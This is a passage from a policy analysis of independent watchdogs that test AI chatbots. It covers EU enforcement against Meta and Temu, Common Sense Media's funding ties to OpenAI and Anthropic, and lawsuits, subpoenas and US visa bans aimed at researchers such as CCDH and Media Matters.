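European decisions about other kinds of service give a better idea of how officials use such research. In April 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) describes Meta's risk assessment as "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because it contradicted evidence from across the EU that roughly 10–12% of under-13s use one or both services. The Commission acknowledges help from many civil-society organisations but doesn't say what each contributed. It also had Meta's internal data and documents, which no watchdog could have obtained.

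The case against the shopping platform Temu has reached a final decision. According to Moedani, a Georgian news site, the investigation followed complaints from BEUC, the European consumer federation, and 17 national consumer groups. BEUC later published tests that found phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, in toys at 240 times the legal limit. The European Commission then paid an independent organisation to buy and test products. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys were dangerous.

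In May 2026 the European Commission fined Temu €200 million for its poor risk assessment. Among other faults, the Commission found that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service, "including public reports and testing" (*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Watchdogs produce that kind of evidence, so a company that ignores a relevant report now takes a legal risk.

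On 3 December the European Commission made a similar criticism of Meta over scam advertisements. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly reports, and suggests that future assessments consider the best available evidence on scammers' tactics.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) had already concluded in September, in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), that platforms can't rely on opaque internal judgements and must engage with independent research. The Temu decision supports that conclusion, but the findings against Meta are preliminary and Meta can still contest them. CCDH also has an interest in the outcome, since it produces research that platforms would have to read.

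None of this has yet been tried on a chatbot. The European Commission's list of enforcement actions up to late July 2026 includes fines for X, Temu and the shopping platform AliExpress, but none for an AI product. The process is also slow. The Commission took 19 months to fine Temu after opening the case, while ChatGPT for Teens has existed for less than four months. The version of a chatbot that a watchdog tested may be gone by the time anyone investigates, whereas an official laboratory can buy the same charger and retest it. The Commission can order a company to preserve records, as it did with X in January 2025, but with chatbots it would need to do so early.

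### Can campaign research serve as evidence?

Research that a group did for a campaign may be discredited under questioning in court. The group chose the prompts, often scored the answers itself and had already called for new laws. A company's lawyers can ask about all of this, and a judge may refuse to admit a report if nobody who did the work can testify about it.

Findings can also sound more certain as other people repeat them. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure was an estimate from a sample, so the true number could be lower. CCDH also counted pictures of people in swimwear, some of which may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. A defence lawyer would point this out and could use it to cast doubt on the rest of the case.

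A finding can be useful even if it wouldn't prove a case in court. It can give an authority a reason to collect better evidence, as the consumer groups' complaints did with Temu. It can also show that a company ignored a warning, even if the warning was imprecise. To keep its work usable, a watchdog should save the full conversations, account settings, dates and scoring sheets so that a state's own expert can repeat the test.

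### The cost of bringing a case

Small charities can rarely afford a lawsuit against an AI company, or the staff time to answer a regulator's questions for two years. Filing a complaint with a regulator reduces this problem because the regulator pays for the investigation. For example, EU DisinfoLab reported that in September 2026 the nonprofit What To Fix filed a DSA complaint in the Netherlands over Meta's failure to act on pages that earned money and had links to organisations under EU sanctions. Groups can also share the work, as BEUC's members did.

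Filing a complaint takes legal knowledge that a patients' helpline is unlikely to have. Britain's criteria favour organisations that already have a public reputation, and an attorney general can choose the cases that attract most attention. Cases about harm to children have done well under this system. A case about wrong medical information that affects a small group of patients may have to wait unless a larger organisation takes it up.

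### Liability and what companies share

The prospect of a lawsuit may also make companies more secretive. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, accuses the company of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Lawsuit against OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman claims company concealed serious risks*. Any warning that an employee writes down or a charity sends in could become evidence in such a case. OpenAI published a frank account of the flattering version of GPT-4o, in which it disclosed that some testers had felt something was off. A cautious lawyer might now advise against publishing such an account, and might also worry about advisory councils and partner channels, because they too create a record of what the company was told.

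Outsiders can't easily measure how often this happens because they don't see what a company has decided not to share. The worry is reasonable, but ignorance protects a company less than it might hope. Under Oregon's law, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law, so leaving a charity's report unread may not protect it. Temu paid a fine for not looking hard enough. American courts also generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof that the earlier product was faulty, which removes one reason not to fix a fault.

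None of these rules protects, or should protect, a company that recorded a serious warning and then ignored it. But regulators could reduce the penalty for a company that promptly told affected groups about a fault and let them check the repair, which would give its lawyers a reason to favour openness. Legal duties to report can partly replace voluntary sharing, since a company that stops inviting charities to its workshops must still file DSA risk assessments. It can still leave out what matters, as X did with Grok, unless the Commission is willing to penalise the omission.

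## Funding, selection and the independence of watchdogs

Some AI companies help fund the groups that examine them. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, takes money from Anthropic and from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and it tests both companies' chatbots. There is no sign that either funder has dictated a result. But a watchdog can lose its independence without such interference through capture, in which an overseer gradually aligns with the interests of those it oversees. For example, a director worried about next year's grant may decide to test another company's product first.

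### How independence can weaken

| Route | What may happen | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grants that may not be renewed | The group avoids or delays criticism of a funder | Milder or later findings about funders than about similar companies, especially before a renewal |
| Access that a company can withdraw | The group tones down a report to keep its access | Criticism that fades once access begins, or a company that drops a group after a harsh report |
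| Secrecy terms | The group learns of a harm but can't tell the public | The contract itself, or unexplained gaps in a report |
| Joint campaigns | The group asks for less than it used to | Its demands before and after the alliance |
| Staff moving between the two sides | People go easy on a past or future employer | Lenient work by someone who came from the company or soon joined it |
| Companies choosing agreeable partners | The company hears mostly from groups that already like its plans | Invitation lists that leave out critics with equal expertise |

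Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. A group may criticise a funder less because the funder makes a safer product. The best evidence therefore comes from comparing how the group treats the funder and a similar company that gives nothing, or comparing the group's work before and after the money arrived. Outsiders often can't make these comparisons because they can't see which tests a group decided not to run.

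The choice of partners is just as hard to judge. In April 2026 OpenAI published proposals for protecting children from sexual exploitation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026) reports that OpenAI took advice from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the Attorney General Alliance and Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* includes praise from the Alliance. On the day the proposals were published, the campaign group Fairplay dismissed them as "half-measures" that ignored many other harms (Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026)). OpenAI had good reason to consult its partners, who know a great deal about abuse images. But its decision to focus on sexual exploitation also largely determined who would comment on the proposals.

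### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced a partnership in January 2024 to produce AI guidelines and educational materials for families. But the following year, Common Sense co-sponsored a California bill to restrict children's use of chatbots, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology firms fought it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. Common Sense titled its response *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*.

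Jim Steyer, who founded and runs Common Sense, then proposed a ballot measure to set new rules, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. Each had a clause under which the measure with more votes would win. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense's would have banned children from using some AI systems. OpenAI's would also have required a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature for further protections, according to Senator Padilla's office.

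On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would require companies to estimate users' ages, alert parents to signs of self-harm and submit to independent safety audits, and the state's attorney general would enforce the rules. The compromise dropped some of Common Sense's original provisions, and OpenAI was to put at least $10 million into the campaign, according to a news summary by The Gentle Light.

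Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told KQED that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that such trust mattered for OpenAI's "societal license to be able to operate". Steyer got much of what he wanted, and he had a wealthy ally and no rival measure to beat.

Other advocates were unhappy that he had negotiated alone. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy had expected Common Sense to keep working with the groups that had lobbied for the vetoed bill. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that his group objected to the measure because it covered only "severe harms" and left out emotional distress. The tactics also puzzled Bennett, since campaigners usually start with a demand that is too strong and bargain down. In March, the privacy group EPIC joined a coalition that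 asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026) complained that the measure limited families' ability to sue and let a company write the rules for its own conduct.

By then, Common Sense had met its critics, and the partners had put the measure on hold to negotiate with legislators instead. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026), issued on 26 March, Steyer backed a new bill and praised its authors for "doing what the industry has refused to do".

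As part of the campaign, three OpenAI lawyers formed a committee called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition on 8 January, according to Mysterium VPN's summary of an investigation by the San Francisco Standard. Emails to child-safety groups described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* relays the Standard's finding that OpenAI paid for the whole coalition and that several supporters did not know this. The leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling". At least two organisations left the coalition, according to Futurism.

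OpenAI had disclosed its role only in the committee's registered name, which appears in OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026) and contains the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But a small charity is unlikely to search California's campaign-finance records before deciding whether to sign a list of reasonable-sounding policies.

Newsom signed the new bill, SB 1119, on 10 September. It limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies that fail to act could be legally liable. OpenAI supported the bill too.

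Common Sense asked for less after joining forces with OpenAI, which is one of the signs in the table, but that isn't enough to prove capture. A campaigner may sensibly prefer a likely partial success to a possible defeat, and Common Sense went on to back a law that exposes companies to liability. OpenAI's gain is easier to see, because it kept using the group's reputation after the measure had stalled. In a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1119, OpenAI (2026) cited its "leadership" on the joint measure and linked to Common Sense's press release. It also presented ChatGPT for Teens, which the Youth AI Safety Institute was testing at the time, as proof of its own commitment.

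### The Institute's money and its ratings

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute opened on 5 May 2026. Its budget is $20 million a year, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026). Common Sense Media (2026) listed Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as "industry-related funders" in its launch announcement, alongside several investors and the Walton Family Foundation. It promised the Institute "complete editorial independence over published results". Current employees and affiliates of funders can't join the Institute's board of advisors, but former ones can. John Giannandrea, an advisor, used to lead AI work at Google and Apple.

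Bruce Reed, who leads the Institute, told Hendrix that companies have no say in its tests or in what it publishes, and that they already yell at Common Sense "all the time" about its ratings. He also said the Institute would leave lobbying to Common Sense, its parent organisation. This protects the testers from some political pressure but doesn't make them independent of Common Sense, which raises money from companies it may also negotiate laws with.

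By December the list of funders had grown to include the Hewlett Foundation and the Bezos Family Foundation. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *We're crash-testing AI* acknowledges that some funders make products the Institute tests, but it doesn't give funding amounts. These would be useful to know because the Institute could carry on without $1 million a year from the OpenAI Foundation, but losing $8 million a year could mean dismissing a large part of the staff.

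The Foundation's money should also count as company money for this purpose. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's business. The "philanthropic" label also needs some care, because several of those donors are professional investors whose firms may own shares in AI companies.

In October the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The product failed in three of the Institute's five most serious categories of harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Institute called on OpenAI to stop marketing the product for now and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

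That rating is good evidence that a grant from the OpenAI Foundation didn't stop the Institute from criticizing one of OpenAI's most important products for children. But it is one decision from the Institute's first year, and nobody yet knows whether the Foundation will renew its support. Outsiders would notice if the Foundation withdrew completely, but not if it halved its grant, because the amounts are secret. The rating also came four weeks after Newsom had signed the law, when a dispute could no longer damage a joint campaign. The same rating in February would have been stronger evidence, although the Institute began its tests in July and may have published when it was ready.

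Common Sense and the Institute have rated other companies' products too.

| Product | Does its maker fund the Institute? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes, Anthropic | Moderate risk |
| ChatGPT-5 | Yes, through the OpenAI Foundation | High risk |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Yes, through the OpenAI Foundation | Unacceptable risk |
| Google's Gemini for schools | Not listed | High risk |
| AI features of Google Search | Not listed | Unacceptable risk |
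| Grok | Not listed | Unacceptable risk |

The mildest rating went to a funder's product, which may raise suspicions of favoritism, but six ratings of such different products can't establish a bias. The rating of Claude also has some outside support. In "Killer Apps", a test by a different watchdog, Claude discouraged violence far more often than nine other chatbots. A reader could just as easily suspect that the damaging report on ChatGPT was too harsh, since a rival of OpenAI helped to pay for it. The Institute could address both suspicions by running the same prompts on every chatbot in the same week and hiding from its scorers which company's answers they are reading.

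A watchdog can help a funder most by never testing its product, and the published ratings won't show that a test was skipped. Fowler, in *What is AI doing to our kids?*, writes that the Institute eventually hopes to test dozens of the most-used AI products regularly. If it published a rule for choosing them, such as testing every chatbot above a certain number of teenage users once a year, anyone could see whether it had skipped one. Fowler also mentions testing models before release, which would make the Institute depend on companies for access as well as money.

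### A research pledge and a resignation

In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international research network on children and AI, on terms that address the fear of suppressed results. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and their findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. A promise to publish is more specific than a general assurance of editorial independence, because outsiders can check whether each funded project produced a report.

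The terms leave the choice of questions more open to influence. OpenAI says its money supports tools for measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children. That is useful, but a team that builds a questionnaire may never find out whether ChatGPT's alerts reach parents. The sum is also a fifth of what OpenAI had pledged to the ballot campaign, so a network that wants to continue will have to find more money, possibly from OpenAI.

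Groups that dislike an arrangement can leave it. In October 2020, Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI, which technology companies had founded four years earlier to work out good practice with nonprofits. In its letter, Access Now complained that civil society's role was shrinking and said it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil-society groups systematically. It also preferred to spend its time where it could do more good, as more governments were considering outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition.

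There is a reasonable case for the Partnership. Shared guidance takes years to affect a company's habits, and a forum that includes companies is unlikely to campaign for a ban on what they sell. It still had 126 partner organisations in 2024. But when the members who want a ban leave, the rest will agree with the companies more often, even though no company picked them for that reason. Anyone counting the nonprofits in such a body should therefore also ask which ones have left, and why.

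### Who holds the watchdogs to account?

Watchdogs also have donors and political goals, and critics can make a serious case against them. A group that reports an alarming failure gets news coverage, which brings donations. If the report is wrong, the group may have to publish a correction, but the company may already have lost customers. Common Sense wrote a ballot measure that would have required alerts to parents. Its Institute then tested whether such alerts worked, and a failure strengthened the case for the kind of law Common Sense wanted.

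No one elected these groups to speak for children or patients, and they sometimes disagree about what those people need. In August 2026 California's Senate passed a separate bill, AB 1709, that bars social media from offering "addictive" features to users under 16. Common Sense Media (2026) co-sponsored it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked Newsom to veto it because, Lecher reports, the group thought it would in effect ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from "essential information and experiences". Both groups say they are defending young people.

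OpenAI has itself made the argument about money, saying it suspects that wealthy competitors may be funding some of the small groups that opposed its change to a for-profit structure. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary has said that the company's legal demands on these groups, which the next chapter covers, are meant to expose conflicts of interest. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups, replied that its people "actually care about this" (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*). They probably do, but sincere people can still have a donor with an interest in the result, so it is fair to ask who funds them. OpenAI is badly placed to ask, however, because O'Leary is also the contact named in the filing for the coalition that asked charities for support without mentioning OpenAI.

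The best reply to these concerns is that nobody has to take a watchdog's word for its results. A watchdog can't order a company to change anything, so it has to persuade people, and it can give them the means to check its claims. If it publishes its prompts, account settings and scoring rules, a sceptic can look for unfair questions. If it also releases the conversations, the sceptic can score them again. Common Sense said at the Institute's launch that it would build open-source tests for developers to run on their own models, which would let OpenAI repeat the work with its own staff.

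Advance comment has already been useful because OpenAI's reply to the Institute's draft exposed a weakness in the test of parental alerts. The Institute would gain more credibility by saying how many accounts the weakness affected than by making another statement about independence.

Replication is a stronger check. According to Newsroom America, the Center for Countering Digital Hate also found that alerts to parents failed. But both groups campaign for stricter rules, and both may have tested accounts too soon after linking them. Replication by a university team with no position on the law would be more convincing.

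These checks don't resolve the complaint about representation. A careful test can establish that an alert didn't arrive, but not whether a 15-year-old should be allowed to use a chatbot alone at night. A legislature should treat a watchdog's view on that question as an opinion like anyone else's. A group that claims to speak for a community should be able to say whom it asked and whether they disagreed. A patients' charity with members and a helpline can do this more easily than a research group that has only a mailing list.

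### Safeguards for funded work

Research on medicines provides the best evidence that company money can affect results. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were about 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. A watchdog's test of a chatbot differs from a drug trial, and the Institute's harsh rating went against its funder's interest, but the review is still a good reason to want safeguards beyond a promise of honesty.

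**Pooled funds** combine money from several donors, and a separate board decides how to spend it. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has worked roughly like this since 1980, with the American government and vehicle makers each paying half. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked a Harvard study that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The institute commissioned a reanalysis, which largely confirmed the study in 2000. The vehicle makers did not welcome the result, but the institute survived. The arrangement might be harder to copy for chatbots while no government pays half the cost.

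Under **fixed terms**, a donor commits money for several years and can't withdraw it over a bad result. A three-year grant paid in advance would let a group publish two or three harsh reports before it had to think about renewal. There is little direct evidence from watchdogs on how well this works, and the worry about renewal may return in the final year. A group can reduce that worry further by limiting how much of its budget any one company provides.

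Watchdog groups need publication rights in grant agreements as much as in access agreements. The contract should also set a deadline after which the group may publish even if the funder hasn't finished commenting. These terms prevent a company from suppressing a report, but it can still pay only for questions likely to have favorable answers, which may be part of what happened in the drug studies. Someone other than the funder therefore has to choose what to test, and should publish the reasons.

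Disclosure of funding is the least expensive safeguard, but also the easiest to overrate. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure worked better in California, where at least two organisations left OpenAI's coalition once they knew who was paying. They could act on the information because they were deciding whether to stay and had alternatives. A parent reading a safety rating can do less with a list of donors, particularly one without amounts or end dates.

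## Lawsuits, subpoenas and travel bans against watchdogs

Watchdogs that turn down company money can still face pressure from companies' lawyers or from governments. X has sued two groups that criticised it, OpenAI has demanded private messages from some of its critics, and the US government has tried to keep five people out of the country over their work on online speech. None of these disputes began with a test of a chatbot, and no AI company appears to have sued a watchdog over such a test. But people who test chatbots use some of the same methods as the groups in these disputes, such as automated data collection and fake accounts, and criticise some of the same companies.

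### X's suit against CCDH

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023 over its research on hate speech and false claims on the network. According to Kolodny, in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*, X accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. But its legal claims were mostly about how CCDH had obtained its data. X said the group had broken its terms of service by scraping (collecting posts automatically with software) and had used someone else's login to get into a commercial database. It wanted compensation for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

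Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He found it "evident" that X wanted to punish CCDH for criticising it, Roth reported for The Verge. X hadn't sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the research was false, but it still sought damages for what advertisers did after reading the research. Several civil-liberties groups had asked the court to reject this use of contract law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

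X has a legitimate interest in controlling scraping, which can expose users' data and cost the company money, but those costs don't include an advertiser's decision to leave. The 2024 ruling doesn't give researchers a general right to collect data, because a company that could prove a direct loss from the scraping itself might do better in court. X also appealed, so the decision may not be final.

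### X's suits against Media Matters

Media Matters for America, a left-leaning US media monitoring group, reported in November 2023 that major companies' ads were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", according to the ACLU of DC's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), and X sued in Texas within days.

X argued that Media Matters had manufactured the result by using an account that followed extremists and big brands, then repeatedly refreshing the page until the advertisements it wanted appeared. X said almost no real user had seen those pairings. Media Matters stands by its report. An AI company could make the same complaint about a persona test. The complaint is a fair criticism of how much such research can show, and X could have answered the report by publishing its own figures. Media Matters should owe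 damages only if it misled readers about what it had found.

The courts have been slow to reach that question. A Texas judge who owned stock in Tesla, Musk's car company, let the case go ahead in August 2024 (Robertson, *Judge who owns Tesla stock greenlights X lawsuit against critics*). The two sides then argued over whether the case belonged in California, and in July 2025 an appeals court told the Texas court to reconsider the issue (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid*, 2025). The case was still in Texas in April 2026, when the judge ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026).

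X also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. A California judge ordered X to stop pursuing Media Matters abroad, but a federal appeals court lifted that order in December 2025. The appeals judges thought Media Matters had waited too long to ask for the order, according to Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*.

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, opened an investigation into Media Matters on the day X sued and demanded records from the group. MediaPost's *Court Upholds Block On Texas AG's Probe Of Media Matters* reports that a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking his demand, citing "uncontested evidence" that he meant to retaliate. Media Matters has also sued the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, over a separate investigation, and that case was still active in May 2026.

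### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy interrupted Nathan Calvin's dinner to hand him a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, from OpenAI. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, an AI-safety nonprofit that had criticised OpenAI's plans to restructure and worked on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. According to his account, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI asked for all his private communications about the bill. Encode also received a subpoena.

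The Midas Project, which had published a critical 50-page report on OpenAI, got a nearly identical demand. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, learned of it when his roommate texted that a man was at the door with legal documents (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*).

OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, one of its founders. OpenAI (2025) had filed counterclaims that April accusing him of making it "his project to take down OpenAI". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case and that the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that sending a sheriff is standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

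OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk, its opponent in court, was paying its critics. But it could have limited its requests to any funding from Musk and any messages to or from him. Its request for Calvin's communications about a state bill went far beyond that. Calvin says Musk isn't involved with Encode. Johnston says his group has never taken Musk's money, and that he would have told OpenAI so if it had asked.

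Governor Newsom signed the bill despite the subpoenas, before Calvin had publicly described his experience. Neither OpenAI nor the two groups seem to have announced how the demands ended.

### The American entry bans

In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans. The policy soon reached beyond officials. That December, a cable told consular staff to check skilled workers' visa applications for past work in fact-checking, content moderation, and trust and safety. On 23 December, 18 days after the European Commission had fined X, Rubio barred five people from the country. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia set out why he named each of them.

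| Person | Role | What the government objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Thierry Breton | Former European commissioner | A 2024 letter warning Musk of penalties under EU law |
| Imran Ahmed | Head of CCDH | Research on hate and disinformation, and campaigns aimed at platforms and advertisers |
| Clare Melford | Head of the Global Disinformation Index | Ratings of news sites by their risk of disinformation |
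| Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg | HateAid, a German nonprofit | Helping people who suffer online abuse to get it removed and seek redress |

Rubio accused all five of leading efforts to "coerce American platforms to censor" views they opposed. His department also argues that decisions about who may enter the country are foreign policy, which judges should largely leave to the government. The coercion accusation has some force against Breton, whose letter had a regulator's power behind it. It is much weaker against the other four, because a nonprofit can complain to a platform or talk to its advertisers but can't fine it.

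Ahmed had the most to lose because he lives in Washington as a permanent resident and Rubio had also found him deportable. He sued on 24 December, and shortly after midnight a judge barred officials from arresting him, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025).

That protection lasted until September 2026. Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's suit because a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction, although he "very well may have valid causes of action" (Singh and Raymond (2026), *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). The ruling was probably the one in July on Mohsen Mahdawi, a pro-Palestinian activist, which held that his challenge to his detention belonged in immigration court (Sundaram (2026), *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia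 student activist from ICE detention*). Preska kept the ban on arresting Ahmed in force for five more business days so that he could appeal, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate asked her to extend it.

Responding to the dismissal, Ahmed brought up CCDH's count of Grok's sexualised images. Rubio made his original decision on 19 December, before the surge in those images, so the count can't explain it, though it may have made the group less welcome in Washington afterwards.

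Researchers have had more success against the policy as a whole. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. On 14 July, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment by penalising people for their viewpoint. The government had argued that Ahmed's case was an individual decision separate from the policy, but its own documents linked the two.

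The two judges reached different results partly because the plaintiffs were different. Ahmed was challenging his own removal, and by law such challenges go to immigration judges. The Coalition can't be deported, so it has no immigration case in which to object. Boasberg expressly avoided ruling on any individual visa or deportation, so his order gives Ahmed only limited help. On 4 November, Boasberg granted the Coalition's request to confirm that the suspension covers a disputed paragraph, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, which lists the case as ongoing.

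### How a losing case can still do damage

A group bears most of the cost of a lawsuit long before anyone wins. Media Matters had spent millions of dollars by December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025), and Robertson attributes layoffs there to the litigation. For a small charity, even an unlikely lawsuit can make a test too expensive. Suppose a charity with an income of $1 million a year sees a 3% chance that a report will bring a lawsuit, and that winning it would cost $2 million. The expected cost is $60,000, which may be more than the cost of the test itself. That figure also understates the risk, because if the lawsuit came, the charity would run out of money before it won.

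Insurance normally solves this kind of problem, but Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news coverage of the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. He suggested that making an organisation "uninsurable" could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation does. This is his account, and the insurers may have had other reasons, but an insurer would probably notice a subpoena from a large company.

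Demands for documents also affect people who never chose to be part of a public dispute. An employee whose name is given to X may fear harassment, and someone who leaked information to a watchdog may fear losing their job. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Media Matters* argues that courts should require a stronger showing of need before ordering a group to reveal such associations, because the order itself can discourage lawful activity.

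Legal pressure may also drive donors away. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, faced a congressional subpoena, broad demands for documents and private lawsuits. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the programme lost its funding and leaders under this pressure and wound down. Stanford denied in 2024 that it had dismantled the programme because of outside pressure, and said the programme's founding grants were running out. Both explanations may be partly right, since a donor deciding whether to replace an expiring grant will consider the legal risk.

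### What researchers say they have stopped doing

No survey seems to have counted the tests of AI products that groups have dropped for fear of a lawsuit or a visa ban. The best evidence is in sworn statements from the Coalition's case. The Coalition's noncitizen members refused to put their names to its report on the state of the field. Some asked to be removed from its website, and many stopped signing in at events or keeping notes of their discussions. One member stayed away from the Coalition's 2025 summit in Berlin for fear of not getting back into the United States.

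The Coalition suspended its American events and split its yearly summit in two so that nobody would have to cross a border, which cost an extra tens of thousands of dollars. It also shelved planned workshops on getting access to data. The government dismissed the members' worries as "ipse dixit anxiety", meaning fear supported only by their own word. Boasberg disagreed, because Rubio had already acted against the heads of two member organisations and threatened to add more names.

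These statements come from people who wanted to win a case, and they can't show how common such decisions are. They also mostly concern social-media research. CCDH itself kept working. It published "Killer Apps" in March 2026 and "Safety Not Found" in November, and Ahmed lectured on the dangers of chatbots to a Cambridge conference by video call in April (AFP's *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026)). But CCDH is well known and has lawyers. If another group quietly decides against its first chatbot test, no one can count that decision.

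### Early-dismissal laws and their limits

FIRE, an American free-speech group, calls X's suit against Media Matters a classic SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation". Such a suit uses the cost of going to court to punish a critic. Most American states have laws against SLAPPs. California's lets a defendant ask the judge early on to strike out a claim that targets speech on a public issue. The company suing then has to show that it has a realistic chance of winning. If it can't, the judge strikes out the claim, and the company normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

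Breyer used this law to strike out X's state-law claims against CCDH about eight months after X sued. X's case against Media Matters was in Texas, which also has an early-dismissal law, but federal courts there don't apply it, and there is no national equivalent. This helps explain why X wanted to keep the case in Texas and Media Matters wanted to move it to California. EU countries had until May 2026 to adopt protections against cross-border suits of this kind, but X filed its Irish case well before then.

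Other kinds of pressure need other protections.

| Pressure | Main protection | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over published research | Early-dismissal law | Depends on the state, the court and the country |
| Subpoena in someone else's lawsuit | A judge can narrow or cancel it | The group has to pay a lawyer to ask |
| Investigation by an official | A judge can block it as retaliation | The group needs evidence of the official's motive |
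| Visa ban or deportation | The First Amendment | A court may have no power to hear the person's own case |

Early-dismissal laws also shouldn't protect a group that invents its results. A company with good evidence that a watchdog faked a conversation can still sue and avoid early dismissal. The laws mainly help watchdogs when a company dislikes a finding but can't show that it's false.

### Reporting privately before publishing

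A group that fears a lawsuit has reasons both for and against telling a company about a fault before publishing. Advance notice can catch mistakes, as it did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of parental alerts. It also helps in court, because a group that asked for comment and corrected its errors is harder to portray as reckless.

A useful flaw report also gives the company much of what it would need for a case against whoever filed it. The epilepsy charity's hypothetical report in an earlier chapter named its senior nurse and gave the dates and exact method. If a tester posed as a 13-year-old or collected answers automatically, such details could show that they broke the terms of service. The company also gets weeks to send a threatening letter before the public learns of the flaw.

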